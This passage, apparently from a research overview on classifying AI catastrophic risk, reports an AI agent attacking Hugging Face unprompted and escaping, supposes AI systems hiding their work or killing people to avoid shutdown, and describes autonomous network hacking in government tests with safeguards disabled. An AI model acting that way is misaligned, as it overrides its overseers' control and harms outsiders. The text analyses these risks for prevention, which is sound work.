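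The advisers traced the disaster back to a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry and a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production. They could have gone back to the 1960s, when, according to the commission's report, ministries compared three reactor designs for Chernobyl. The one they eventually built had the worst engineering and economic ratings, but its equipment was easier to get. For an engineer, the finding about the rods is more useful than the one about culture because someone can replace a rod, although a better culture might have got the rods replaced in 1983.

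The argument continued after the second explanation. Anatoly Dyatlov, the former deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that investigators were still repeating a mistake about the cooling water that he had pointed out in 1987. He had an obvious interest in clearing his name, but the advisers themselves had warned that new information might change the explanation again.

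### Did railway timetables cause a war?

The railway explanation of the First World War traces the cause much further back from the harm and is much harder to test. The historian A. J. P. Taylor popularised it in *War by Timetable* (1969). A government that departed from its timetable risked leaving its army in chaos while its neighbours' armies assembled. Germany's plan was the most dangerous because it relied on defeating France before Russia's slower army was ready, so waiting after Russia began to mobilise would have put the plan at risk.

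On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser wanted to send his whole army east, against Russia alone. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him it was impossible to improvise the movement of so many men. But the general in charge of the railways later wrote a book arguing that his trains could have done it. If he was right, the obstacle was partly Moltke's unwillingness to change the plan.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg objects more generally that political leaders did not lose control of events to their generals' timetables, because they understood that mobilisation would probably mean war and went ahead anyway. Waltz describes an episode that fits this view. In 1891 a French general told the Tsar that mobilising amounted to declaring war, since it forced a neighbour to mobilise too, and the Tsar agreed. This shows how tightly the powers' plans were linked, but also that by 1914 at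 least one government had known about the danger for 23 years.

Waltz put more weight on the alliances, which by 1914 had divided Europe into two evenly matched blocs, so that a gain for either was a loss for the other. Slower or more flexible railways might have given diplomats a few more days, but it is unclear whether they would have used the time to make peace. Unlike the pedestrian's walk that Volvo could simulate 20 times, the summer of 1914 cannot be rerun with different railways. The example therefore illustrates Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea well but is weak evidence for it.

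### Is structure a category or part of every chain?

If competition, weak oversight or a bad safety culture lies behind most disasters, "structural" may not belong as a category alongside accidents and misuse. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone treat structure mainly as a perspective, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe did. They suggest asking how much changing people's incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with other measures, rather than asking what share of AI risk is structural.

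Waltz had a similar worry. In a 2001 preface, he explained that he called his three explanations of war "images" because the phrase "levels of analysis" makes it too easy to think that choosing one is a matter of taste. He wanted people to consider individuals and states together with the system they act in.

Clarke and Whittlestone also group cases by whether the environment affected AI or AI affected its environment, following Zwetsloot and Dafoe. They put the Uber crash in the first group, though they mistakenly describe the victim as a passenger. Some of their examples involve neither malice nor incompetence. If competent companies gradually hand control to AI systems to avoid going out of business, neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes the result, which is a good reason to keep a third label.

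In a later comment on the post, Clarke was less keen on labels of any kind. Things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often a complicated mixture of all three. One could name each risk after whichever of these mostly caused it, but Clarke thought it was unclear what "mostly" would mean.

In the Uber crash, for example, an attentive driver would probably have prevented the collision, and the factory-fitted brakes would have prevented it in 85% of Volvo's simulations, so each looks like most of the explanation. The label "structural" is fairly clear if it instead means that changing the incentives would reduce a risk more than changing any one person's behaviour would. It can then apply to accidents, misuse and cases that are neither, and people can use evidence to argue about whether it fits.

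### Blame, prevention and forecasting

Tracing causes further back usually reveals more remedies, as it did for Uber and Chernobyl. It does not have to reduce anyone's guilt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when several people's wrongful acts combine to cause a harm, each of them can be fully liable for it in law, so a driver can remain fully liable even if a manager was also negligent. The common worry that the guilty will escape is more reasonable in public debate, where an organisation that blames its "culture" may never have to name anyone. But stopping early can also protect people, as when the official emphasis on Chernobyl's operators drew attention away from the reactor's designers for six years.

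One answer is that the stopping point should depend on the purpose. Someone who wants to assign blame can stop at the people who had a real choice and knew, or should have known, about the danger. In the Uber case, this would include the driver and perhaps the managers who left her alone in the car, but not the legislators who first allowed cars on the road. Someone who wants to prevent a repeat should go back as far as they can change something, which is further for a government than for a company. A forecaster can ignore most individuals and ask how many such cars will be on the road and how often the software will fail while the driver is bored.

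This answer is mostly right, but the purposes interfere with one another. The NTSB does not assign blame, and the law prevents people who sue for damages from using its reports as evidence. Witnesses therefore risk less by being honest with its investigators. The Soviet experts in Vienna risked much more, and they left out the fact that other countries most needed in order to understand the accident. Different institutions may have to investigate blame and prevention, because it is not enough for one investigator to keep the two questions apart.

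Distal causes look more powerful after a disaster than before it, which is a problem for forecasters. Uber's test cars had travelled the route in Tempe about 50,000 times, and Soviet reactors with the same faults had run for years. Someone who studies only the disasters will overestimate how often such conditions lead to disaster. A forecaster also has to count the times when the conditions were present and nothing happened.

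For a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale, prevention matters far more than blame, because there might be no court or safety board left to investigate. People would have to learn from smaller failures beforehand. The Soviet Union had that chance before Chernobyl, when a 1975 accident at a reactor of the same type near Leningrad revealed major weaknesses, but Chernobyl's operators never learned what caused that accident. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agent was a similar warning for AI developers. California's lawsuit may establish whether OpenAI was at fault, but other companies also need to know exactly how the agent escaped, and a company defending itself in court has less reason to tell them.

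## If AI gives enough power to cause a catastrophe, does it matter who or what uses it?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face without being told to. A criminal who ordered the same attack could have done the same damage, but under the triad it would have counted as misuse instead of an accident. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that for the gravest dangers, how much destructive power AI makes available matters most, and whether people or machines use it is secondary.

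### From understanding to destructive power

Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, writes about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that can outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. But his argument begins with science in general. People who understand some part of nature well enough to do good can usually use that understanding to do harm too. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, and also helped physicists build nuclear weapons. Nielsen doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons.

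In his 2026 essay *Which Future?*, Nielsen gives the example of gene therapy, in which doctors use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. To make treatments safer, researchers have to learn how to control a virus's side effects and the immune response to it. The same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous. Nielsen calls this a heuristic and accepts that whether deep understanding does more good than harm is an empirical question about our universe.

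ASI would speed up this kind of understanding. Human scientists might take centuries to discover a cheap and easy way to kill most of humanity, which Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", or they might never discover one. But a developer who had built one artificial scientist could make a million copies and run each a thousand times faster. If the original thought at human speed, the copies would do a billion years' worth of human thinking every year. (Many experiments would still take as long as they do now, so discoveries would not speed up by nearly as much.)

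Developers could train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects only some to do so. Armed forces are unlikely to accept a system that withholds dangerous knowledge from them, and some open-source groups object to such limits on principle. He also thinks unrestricted systems are easier to build, because "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, whereas people disagree about what an AI should refuse to do and keep changing their minds.

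If this is right, a rogue ASI is only one example of a more general danger. Nielsen applies the same reasoning to brain implants and genetic enhancement, which some people recommend as a way for humans to keep up with AI. Much cleverer humans could also discover recipes for ruin.

Nielsen thinks the usual emphasis on rogue AI has led to two mistakes. Some people cannot believe that a machine would escape human control, so they dismiss existential risk from AI. Others believe it and go into alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Nielsen thinks much of this research hastens the danger. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method researchers developed in the 2010s partly for safety reasons. It made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, which helped ChatGPT become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products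 in history. Its success then helped start an expensive race towards ASI.

Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety", because companies have commercial reasons to pay for it. Microsoft learned this in 2016, when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust. The market is much worse at preventing harm that appears slowly, falls on outsiders or has no single culprit, and he expects many of the harms from ASI to be like that.

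Nielsen compares artificial superintelligence to fire to argue that safety depends on the environment in which people use a system as well as on the system itself. People protect cities from fire with building codes, fire-resistant materials, alarms and fire engines, not by inventing a safe match. He cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fires.

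### What the argument leaves out

A misaligned ASI could cause a catastrophe without a recipe for ruin. Suppose AI systems ran most power stations, farms, ports and hospitals. If they all stopped cooperating, billions of people could die, even if no cheap weapon existed. Nielsen partly concedes this in a postscript he added in June 2025. He says that calling ASI a recipe for ruin was a simplification because the first one would probably be extremely expensive to make, although he expects cheap versions to follow.

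He would still be right to say that the systems in this example have too much power. But that power would come from people handing over control, and would have little to do with the discovery of dangerous technologies. Aligned systems or human operators who could take over would help, but screening orders for dangerous materials would not.

Whether alignment research does more harm than good also depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% from rogue ASI and 10% from people using ASI, ignoring the overlap. If more alignment research cut the risk from rogue ASI to 4% but raised the risk from human use to 14% by making ASI arrive sooner, the total would fall from 20% to 18%. If it raised the risk from human use to 18% instead, the total would rise to 22%. Nielsen's history of ChatGPT is good evidence that one method sped up the industry, but it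 is weaker evidence about research that adds little to a product's appeal, such as looking for hidden aims in a model that already seems well behaved.

An aligned AI might also strengthen society's defences. It could design vaccines, find and fix software faults, or warn scientists that a line of research was too dangerous. People have sometimes given such warnings without AI. In 2024, biologists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, artificial organisms that existing immune defences might not recognise, joined colleagues in warning of the danger and publicly gave up the work. A very capable AI might identify such dangers earlier. But experts can also be badly wrong. Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

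Nielsen wants better defences too. He mentions protecting the buildings where people live and work from airborne disease. He notes that laboratory space designed to contain dangerous microbes costs at most a few times as much as property in San Francisco, with both very roughly $1,000 per square foot. That is far too expensive for most of the world today, but it suggests that rich countries could protect many buildings if outbreaks became bad enough.

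The problem is harder if several groups each have an aligned ASI that obeys only them. *AI Safety in a Vulnerable World*, a post on an online forum, imagines rival powers that each order their AI to destroy the enemy and protect their own citizens. If attacking is much easier than defending, every AI may destroy the enemy but fail to protect its own side, so everyone dies even though each AI tried to follow its orders. A commenter replied that the rivals would probably bargain, because all of them would prefer a deal to destruction. The author doubted that real leaders are rational enough to make bargaining reliable, and noted that a single apocalyptic terrorist would not want a deal.

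Steven Byrnes, who had defended the word "accident" against Krueger, raised the possibility that one ASI will end up in charge of the world, in which case its alignment would matter more than almost anything else. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be only a means to human safety, and one that companies will pay for anyway. He admits that alignment research has complicated effects, and thinks it has probably both brought a single dominant ASI closer and made one less likely.

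This answer is reasonable as career advice but does not resolve Byrnes's objection. Companies have a much stronger incentive to make a system useful and pleasant than to spend an extra year ruling out a flaw that would appear only once the system was powerful, particularly if a rival is close behind.

The source of the harm matters most for choosing safeguards. Nielsen claims that whether ASI gets out of control is not fundamental to whether it poses an existential risk "or how to avert it". The first half of this claim is much more convincing than the second. A company can check the identity of a customer who wants help with dangerous biology, but the Hugging Face case involved no malicious customer. Hiding passwords from an AI agent may stop it if it goes rogue, but will not stop an authorised employee who knows them.

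Nielsen acknowledges these difficulties in the postscript. He denies that he wants anyone to build unaligned ASI, and compares alignment to an Olympic swimmer's arm strength. The swimmer needs strong arms, but one who thinks about nothing else will end up with large biceps and a poor stroke. He also considers the objection that people in 5000 BCE would have expected disaster if they had known how much destructive power their descendants would have, but better institutions prevented it. Nielsen agrees that institutions helped a lot, but sees no guarantee that they will improve quickly enough this time.

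He writes "I wish I knew" when asked what people should do instead. His rough test is whether a person's work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up governance and defences elsewhere in society. Even this test is hard to apply, because anyone who uses AI to build better defences is probably also paying an AI company.

### Are AI agents technology or actors?

Nielsen writes of "humans or out-of-control machines", so he counts machines as possible users of power. Bostrom's scheme has no clear place for machines in that role. In his semi-anarchic default condition, he assumes "recognizably human" motives, and the actors he has in mind are people and states. In a note, he treats the race to superintelligence as a Type-2a danger, in which the developers are the actors and the AI is something they launch.

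That works well for an AI system that does what its user wants. If a terrorist orders an obedient agent to attack a power grid, the terrorist is the actor, and the agent replaces the skilled accomplices who might otherwise have been needed. Such agents could still change Bostrom's calculations. Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 members, according to Nielsen, but most of them knew nothing about its attempts to make and use chemical and biological weapons. A leader who could use AI agents would have less need to recruit competent people and trust them with the secret.

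It works less well for a system with aims of its own. A useful test is whether knowing those aims would help predict what the system will do. An AI that overloads a power line because nobody told it about a fault is best understood as faulty equipment, while one that hides its work so that its overseers will not switch it off is more like an actor. The developer can still be responsible for an AI treated as an actor, just as a zoo is responsible for letting a tiger escape even though the tiger chose whom to attack.

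Counting AI agents as actors significantly changes the arithmetic of Type-1. If a million people can each cause a disaster, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing to do so, the chance of at least one attacker is 63%, but there will rarely be more than three.

Now suppose a million copies of one AI model can each cause the disaster, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that training has given the model a motive to do it. The expected number of willing agents is still one, but there is only a one-in-a-million chance that any copy is willing, in which case all of them are.

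Nobody knows the real chance that a given model has such a motive, and it could be far higher than one in a million. If ten developers each ran a model with an independent 1% chance, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one model had the motive. Developers use similar methods and data, so several models might also have it at once. The example exaggerates how alike copies are, because different instructions and situations can make them behave differently. Even so, needing over a thousand separate human attackers to devastate civilization with a weapon is not reassuring if copies of one model could take their place.

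Copying also has an advantage, because AI developers can change the motives of every copy of a model at once by training it differently. Bostrom expects little from changing people's motives. Alignment research tries to change the motives of AI models, and the ability to reach every copy is a reason to value it more highly than Nielsen does. But one developer's success doesn't change the motives of another developer's model.

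Bostrom's definition of the semi-anarchic default condition requires a recognizably human range of motives. If AI agents with strange motives came to outnumber people, civilization would no longer literally meet that definition, even though it could still have weak policing and weak global governance, and be in more danger than before. The hypothesis would need a small change, such as considering the motives of all capable actors, whether or not they are human.

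AI actors could face similar dangers. Nielsen thinks that even if ASIs replaced humanity, they would have to worry about whatever more powerful minds came after them.

### A danger that exists before anything goes wrong

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a "state of vulnerability" to losing control of AI. A society is in this state when an advanced AI system has enough ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something sets it off, and either has the access it would need or could get it by itself.

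Access has three parts. The deployment context is where people use the system and what for. Affordances are what the system's surroundings make possible, such as sending email, and permissions are what its operators authorise it to do. Stix and colleagues compare an AI that transcribes old documents for an army with one that helps the same army choose targets. The two might be equally likely to malfunction, but a malfunction in the second would probably be much worse.

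People could create a state of vulnerability, for example by letting AI run vital infrastructure because competitors already do. An AI system could also create one by gaining access that nobody meant it to have. Stix and colleagues compare either situation to a bomb that needs only a spark.

An AI catastrophe can start with misalignment or with a "pure malfunction", in which a system stops working as intended. For example, when users asked some early GPT models about a certain rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. That fault was harmless in a chatbot, but an equally unexpected one could be disastrous in a system that controls weapons, even if researchers had completely solved alignment.

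This comes close to Nielsen's view that power matters more than who or what uses it, but Stix and colleagues include fewer triggers. They treat malfunction as necessary for a loss of control, and mention misuse only as a possible cause of malfunction. If a dictator ordered a perfectly obedient AI to cut off a region's electricity, the AI would have the same dangerous access, but it would not be malfunctioning, so this would not be a loss of control in their sense. Their account of access could cover both cases if human orders were added to the triggers.

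Stix and colleagues also expect that a society in a state of vulnerability would eventually lose control of an AI system, because "every deployment is a roll of the dice". How soon this happens depends on the probability of losing control in each deployment. If 1,000 deployments each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a loss of control, the chance of at least one would be 63%. If the chance for each were 0.001%, it would be about 1%. Stix and colleagues don't estimate this probability, and base their conclusion mainly on the difficulty of proving in advance that no serious fault will occur.

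Loss of control varies greatly in severity. "Bounded" loss of control is very damaging and hard to contain, though people can eventually do so, while "strict" loss of control means human extinction. A bounded case could be a national disaster and still fall far short of Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation.

Stix and colleagues advise giving an AI system no more access than its task requires. An AI that only has to read messages, for example, should not be able to send them. This is one of the few safeguards that help against misalignment, ordinary faults and some human attackers, so people can use it without knowing which of these they face. But limiting access also makes AI less useful, so Stix and colleagues expect economic and military pressure to weaken the limits, and think societies will need monitoring and emergency plans as well.

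### Who can already do what?

Hacking currently provides the clearest evidence that AI can replace a skilled attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it contained no deliberate weakness for the models to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The institute worked with a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

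| OpenAI model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. It had reported only in April that a model, Claude Mythos Preview, could complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

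The conditions made the task easier. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that this makes the results a poor guide to public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. A real company might have noticed an intruder within 15 hours.

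Even so, the institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI uses this rating for a model that can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. At the median cost, $10,000 would pay for about 59 runs, so money would hardly be an obstacle for anyone who had such a model without safeguards.

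This capability is serious, but it is not a Type-1 vulnerability. Breaking into one company's network does far less harm than killing 15% of humanity, and software companies can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

Biology looks different because much of the work is physical. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no instructions for reaching them. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

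The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. People with AI were also more likely to get through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

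The models had no separate safety filters to block their answers, so filters cannot explain the low success rate. The models often gave wrong answers on tasks that required choosing particular pieces of DNA, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. Newer models would presumably make fewer mistakes, but a beginner would still have to learn the manual skills.

In the hacking test, the models did everything after a person had set the goal, so the user's skill hardly mattered. A rogue agent or a complete beginner could in principle do the same damage with such a model. In the biology trial, AI could only advise people, and their skill and patience still limited what they achieved. For now, a rogue AI trying to cause a biological disaster would probably need human helpers, willing or deceived. Screening laboratory staff and suppliers' customers could therefore hinder an AI attacker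 as well as a human one, until robots can do most of the laboratory work.

Both studies measured what is possible with particular models, so the number of people with the capability also depends on who can get them. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best commercial ones. That delay is valuable but short compared with the speed of progress. If it were seven months, open-weight models would reach the level of the GPT-6.2 Astra that the institute tested in November 2026 by about June 2027. Organisations would have until then to strengthen their networks against a much larger group of possible attackers. (Running a large model still takes expensive computers, so the group would not include everyone.)

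Nielsen worries about dangerous capabilities spreading, but he is "somewhat reluctantly" in favour of open-weight models at the frontier. Outsiders can test them more thoroughly than a company's private model, and he thinks openness may keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He has low confidence in this view, which fits his concern about powerful companies better than his concern about recipes for ruin.

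### One model with two levels of access

AI companies can release a model to almost everyone while keeping some of its abilities for a smaller group. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

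Other companies vary access in less visible ways. OpenAI makes its Astra model refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers high-risk. On tests designed to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

With tiered access, the number of people who have a dangerous capability depends on who is given access, as well as on whether the technology exists. Suppose 100 million people use the restricted version of a model, 10,000 use a less restricted version, and one person in a million would use the less restricted version to cause a catastrophe if they had it. The larger group would include about 100 such people, but there would be only about a 1% chance that the smaller group included even one. Checks on applicants should reduce that chance further.

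The arrangement does much less to protect against harmful aims in the model itself. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so if its training had gone wrong, both products could be misaligned. Careful vetting of Mythos's customers would not reveal the problem. Anthropic would need other measures, such as monitoring what the model does and limiting what it can access. Customer checks also do not restrain Anthropic itself or a thief who copies the model.

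Tiered access also makes AI companies more central, which Nielsen wants people to avoid. A hospital that wanted to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own network would have to apply to Anthropic, which would decide whether the hospital's reasons were good enough. Once an equally capable open-weight model existed, an attacker could use it without anyone's approval.

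## Can capability, cause and other axes be combined in one scheme?

A planner has to know both who holds a dangerous capability and what might cause the harm, because tiered access does little about a fault in the model itself. Each of the 2019 schemes concentrates on one of these questions, so the obvious next step is to ask both about every risk. Researchers have already built several schemes with two or more axes, and their experience shows the benefits and drawbacks of this approach.

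### Schemes for AI

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made an early attempt at a combined scheme in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which sorted dangerous AI systems by when they became dangerous and why. The examples in the table are his.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer, or even a janitor, sabotages the software | A hacker reverses one sign, and a system for curing cancer tries to cause it |
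| By mistake | The designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system misunderstands an ambiguous command |
| Environment | Scientists run an AI that they found in a signal from extraterrestrials | A cosmic ray flips the bit that kept the system friendly |
| Independently | A system that improves itself develops its own goals | A system behaves well for years, then tries to take over |

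Yampolskiy accepted that a fault can arise both before and after deployment, and that most problems fit several of his categories. He put each problem where he thought it was most likely to occur. The line between the two stages is no clearer today, since an agent can attack outsiders while a company is still testing it, as an OpenAI agent did.

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) started from this matrix and split its causes into two axes, making three axes in all. Their database, based at MIT, contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They had enough information to classify 1,480 of these by cause.

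| Axis | Share of classified risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

"Other" covers unclear cases as well as mixed ones, such as harm that people and AI cause together. The percentages reflect how often experts have written about each kind of risk, not how likely or severe it is.

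None of these axes covers how many people could cause the harm or what incentives they face. Both come up in a second classification, which sorts the same risks into seven domains and 24 narrower types. One type is competition between developers or states. Another is AI with dangerous capabilities, which Slattery and colleagues say could lead to mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or simple failure. The repository therefore treats capability as a topic and doesn't show who has it.

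In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) found a different gap in Yampolskiy's matrix, which assumes that a system's creators share a single intention. Systems with different makers can together do harm that none of the makers planned. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, though prices soon recovered.

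Critch and Russell use a decision tree instead of a matrix. The user works down a list of questions about a harm to society and stops at the first "no":

1. Is one group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for the technology? If not, the problem is diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did its creators expect it to have a major effect on society? If not, the effect was "bigger than expected".
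3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, the effect was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend any harm? If not, this is wilful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, this is criminal weaponisation, and if so, state weaponisation.

The tree classifies every case because each question has only two answers. Safety engineers use the same logic in fault trees. The tree also has only six possible endings, while a grid with five yes-or-no axes would have 32 cells. Critch and Russell point out that a complete classification can still be useless. For example, someone could sort every risk by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

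The wilful indifference category covers the negligence that worried Krueger. The tree's drawback is that the order of the questions matters. In a race between five reckless companies, an analyst who looks at one company will probably choose wilful indifference, while an analyst who looks at all five may stop at diffusion of responsibility.

Chin (2025) applies seven axes to six catastrophic risks in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. One of the six is gradual loss of control, a build-up of smaller disruptions like the one Kasirzadeh describes.

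| Axis | What it distinguishes | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intended or unintended harm | Unintended |
| Competency | AI that succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Variable in the discussion, succeeds in the summary |
| Entity | People, AI or both | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or several | Several |
| Linearity | A simple chain of causes, or one with feedback and cascades | Feedback and cascades |
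| Reach | Harm to those involved, or to outsiders | Those involved |
| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of one | Variable in the discussion, direct in the summary |

Chin then traces one way this could happen, based on the gradual disempowerment scenario. Employers replace people with AI, and those without work can no longer afford to live. Intervening at the beginning is hard because nearly everyone wants capable AI. Most remedies come later, such as managing how AI enters the economy and making sure people's basic needs are met.

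The chain is easier to use than the seven labels. Two of the labels differ between Chin's discussion and summary table, although the same person chose them. The label for reach is also odd. Chin gives the same label to attacks with biological weapons, but most victims of an engineered pandemic would have had nothing to do with making or using the AI.

### Schemes for global catastrophes

Researchers who study all kinds of catastrophes pay more attention to what happens after the first damage. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide a catastrophe into three stages, starting with its origin. The second stage is how it reaches a global scale. It may start large, like an asteroid strike; grow in one or two big steps, as when a few officers launch nuclear missiles; or spread through many small steps, like an epidemic. The third stage is how it could kill everyone. For example, people might carry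 the harm everywhere, a deliberate killer might hunt down survivors, or the environment might become unable to support human life.

The chance of extinction is the probability that a catastrophe starts, multiplied by the probability that it then becomes global and the probability that it then kills everyone. If these are 10%, 20% and 5%, the chance of extinction is 0.1%, and halving any one of them halves it. It therefore makes sense for a planner to look for the probability that is easiest to halve, even if it is not the largest.

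Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classified an AI that wipes out humanity to protect its objectives as unforeseen in origin, because nobody in 2020 knew of a learning algorithm that could behave this way. Now that AI companies publish estimates of this danger, it would fit better in the scheme's category for accidents, which covers harms that people foresee but do not intend.

Avin and colleagues proposed three axes but used only two when they tabulated eight scenarios, including weaponised AI. Their table shows which vital systems each scenario could damage and how the damage might spread. They left out the third axis, the reasons why prevention fails, because the full table would be "difficult to produce in practice". Adding it would require splitting the natural pandemic scenario into several, since a pandemic that spreads because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases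 differs from one that starts with a laboratory leak.

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) object that work on existential risk usually starts from a single event and a direct route to extinction, and they want researchers to consider vulnerabilities and exposures together with hazards. If an AI system attacks hospitals, for example, the attack is the hazard, a flaw in the hospitals' software is a vulnerability, and the number of hospitals that use it is the exposure. A country could reduce its exposure by having its hospitals use several kinds of software, even if it could not prevent the attack or find the flaw. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) similarly lists features that help a hazard grow into a catastrophe, including the erosion of trust and the ability to bypass established emergency responses.

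Manheim's fragile world hypothesis is that technological development may inevitably make society more complex and fragile. If so, an ordinary failure could cause a catastrophe without any especially destructive technology. Manheim treats a fragile world as one kind of vulnerable world in Bostrom's sense.

Suppose a society depends on ten systems, such as electricity, water and payments, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If every system has an equally reliable and independent backup, the chance that at least one system fails along with its backup is about 0.1%. Without backups, and if one failure brings down everything else, the chance of general collapse is about 9.6%. Companies might remove the backups to save money, and nobody would notice the difference in a normal year.

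Neither 2019 scheme has axes for which vital system fails, how the damage spreads, who is exposed, whether the survivors could recover, or at what stage of an AI system's development the danger arises. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural questions might well lead an analyst to a fragile power grid, but the triad would class both it and an arms race as structural. Bostrom's threshold for devastation specifies how bad the outcome must be, but not whether it arrives in an hour or over thirty years, which matters greatly to anyone trying to stop it.

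### Crossing capability with cause

In the grid below, the rows show who could cause the harm and the columns show its main cause. The rough boundary between few and many, a hundred thousand to a million people, comes from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. A case belongs in the bottom row only if an AI system itself chooses the harmful action, so an AI that obeys a terrorist does not count.

| | Malice | Malfunction | Incentives |
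|---|---|---|---|
| Few people | A dictator uses AI weapons to exterminate a people he hates | An AI early-warning system reports a nuclear attack that is not happening, and the government retaliates | Rival developers launch unsafe systems because each expects the other to |
| Many people | Some of the millions of people who can download a model use it to make a pathogen | Disputed: a popular chatbot persuades a large share of young adults to leave their jobs or studies | Employers replace workers with AI until most people have no income or influence |
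| AI systems | Empty so far: an AI system harms people because it wants them to suffer | A misaligned agent escapes and attacks power stations | Disputed: automated companies use up resources that people need to live |

Three of Bostrom's types each fit a single cell: Type-1 is malice among many people, Type-2a is incentives among few, and Type-2b is incentives among many. Type-0 covers only some of the cases in the malfunction column. Bostrom has no type for the dictator or for anything in the bottom row. The columns are close to the triad, although structural risk also covers mistrust and misunderstanding.

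Whether the bottom left cell is empty depends on what malice means. If a misaligned AI killed people to stop them switching it off, it would be harming them as a means to an end rather than because it wanted them to suffer. Someone who counted all deliberate harm as malice would move the escaped agent into this cell and leave only errors in the malfunction cell.

In one of Critch and Russell's fictional stories, more than half of people aged 20 to 30 use the chatbot to talk about stress, and it often advises them to get some distance from the source of their stress. Because it gives whole groups of friends the same advice, many of them leave work or university together. The case could go in the top row, since a single team released the chatbot. The case may not involve a malfunction, because the chatbot worked well in a six-month trial and each piece of advice might be reasonable on its own.

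The automated companies come from another of their stories. Firms let software manage them because firms that refuse go out of business, and eventually the automated firms trade mainly with one another. By the time farmland and drinking water run short, people depend on the firms too much to shut them down easily. At the start, human managers are responding to incentives, which would put the story in the middle or top row. By the end, the software is pursuing goals it learned by imitating business leaders, which an engineer might reasonably call misalignment.

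Manheim's fragile world does not fit the grid at all. If a storm could bring down a society, nobody would need a dangerous capability.

### Adding governance as a third axis

The governance baseline could be a third axis with three values: weak, strong within countries only, and strong within and between countries. The example in the table is an AI model that can design a deadly pathogen.

| Governance | What happens | Cell |
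|---|---|---|
| Weak | Millions of people can use the model and buy the materials, and a few of them are willing to attack | Many people, malice |
| Strong within countries only | Each major power confines the model to military laboratories. Each suspects that the others are making weapons, so it makes some too | Few people, incentives |
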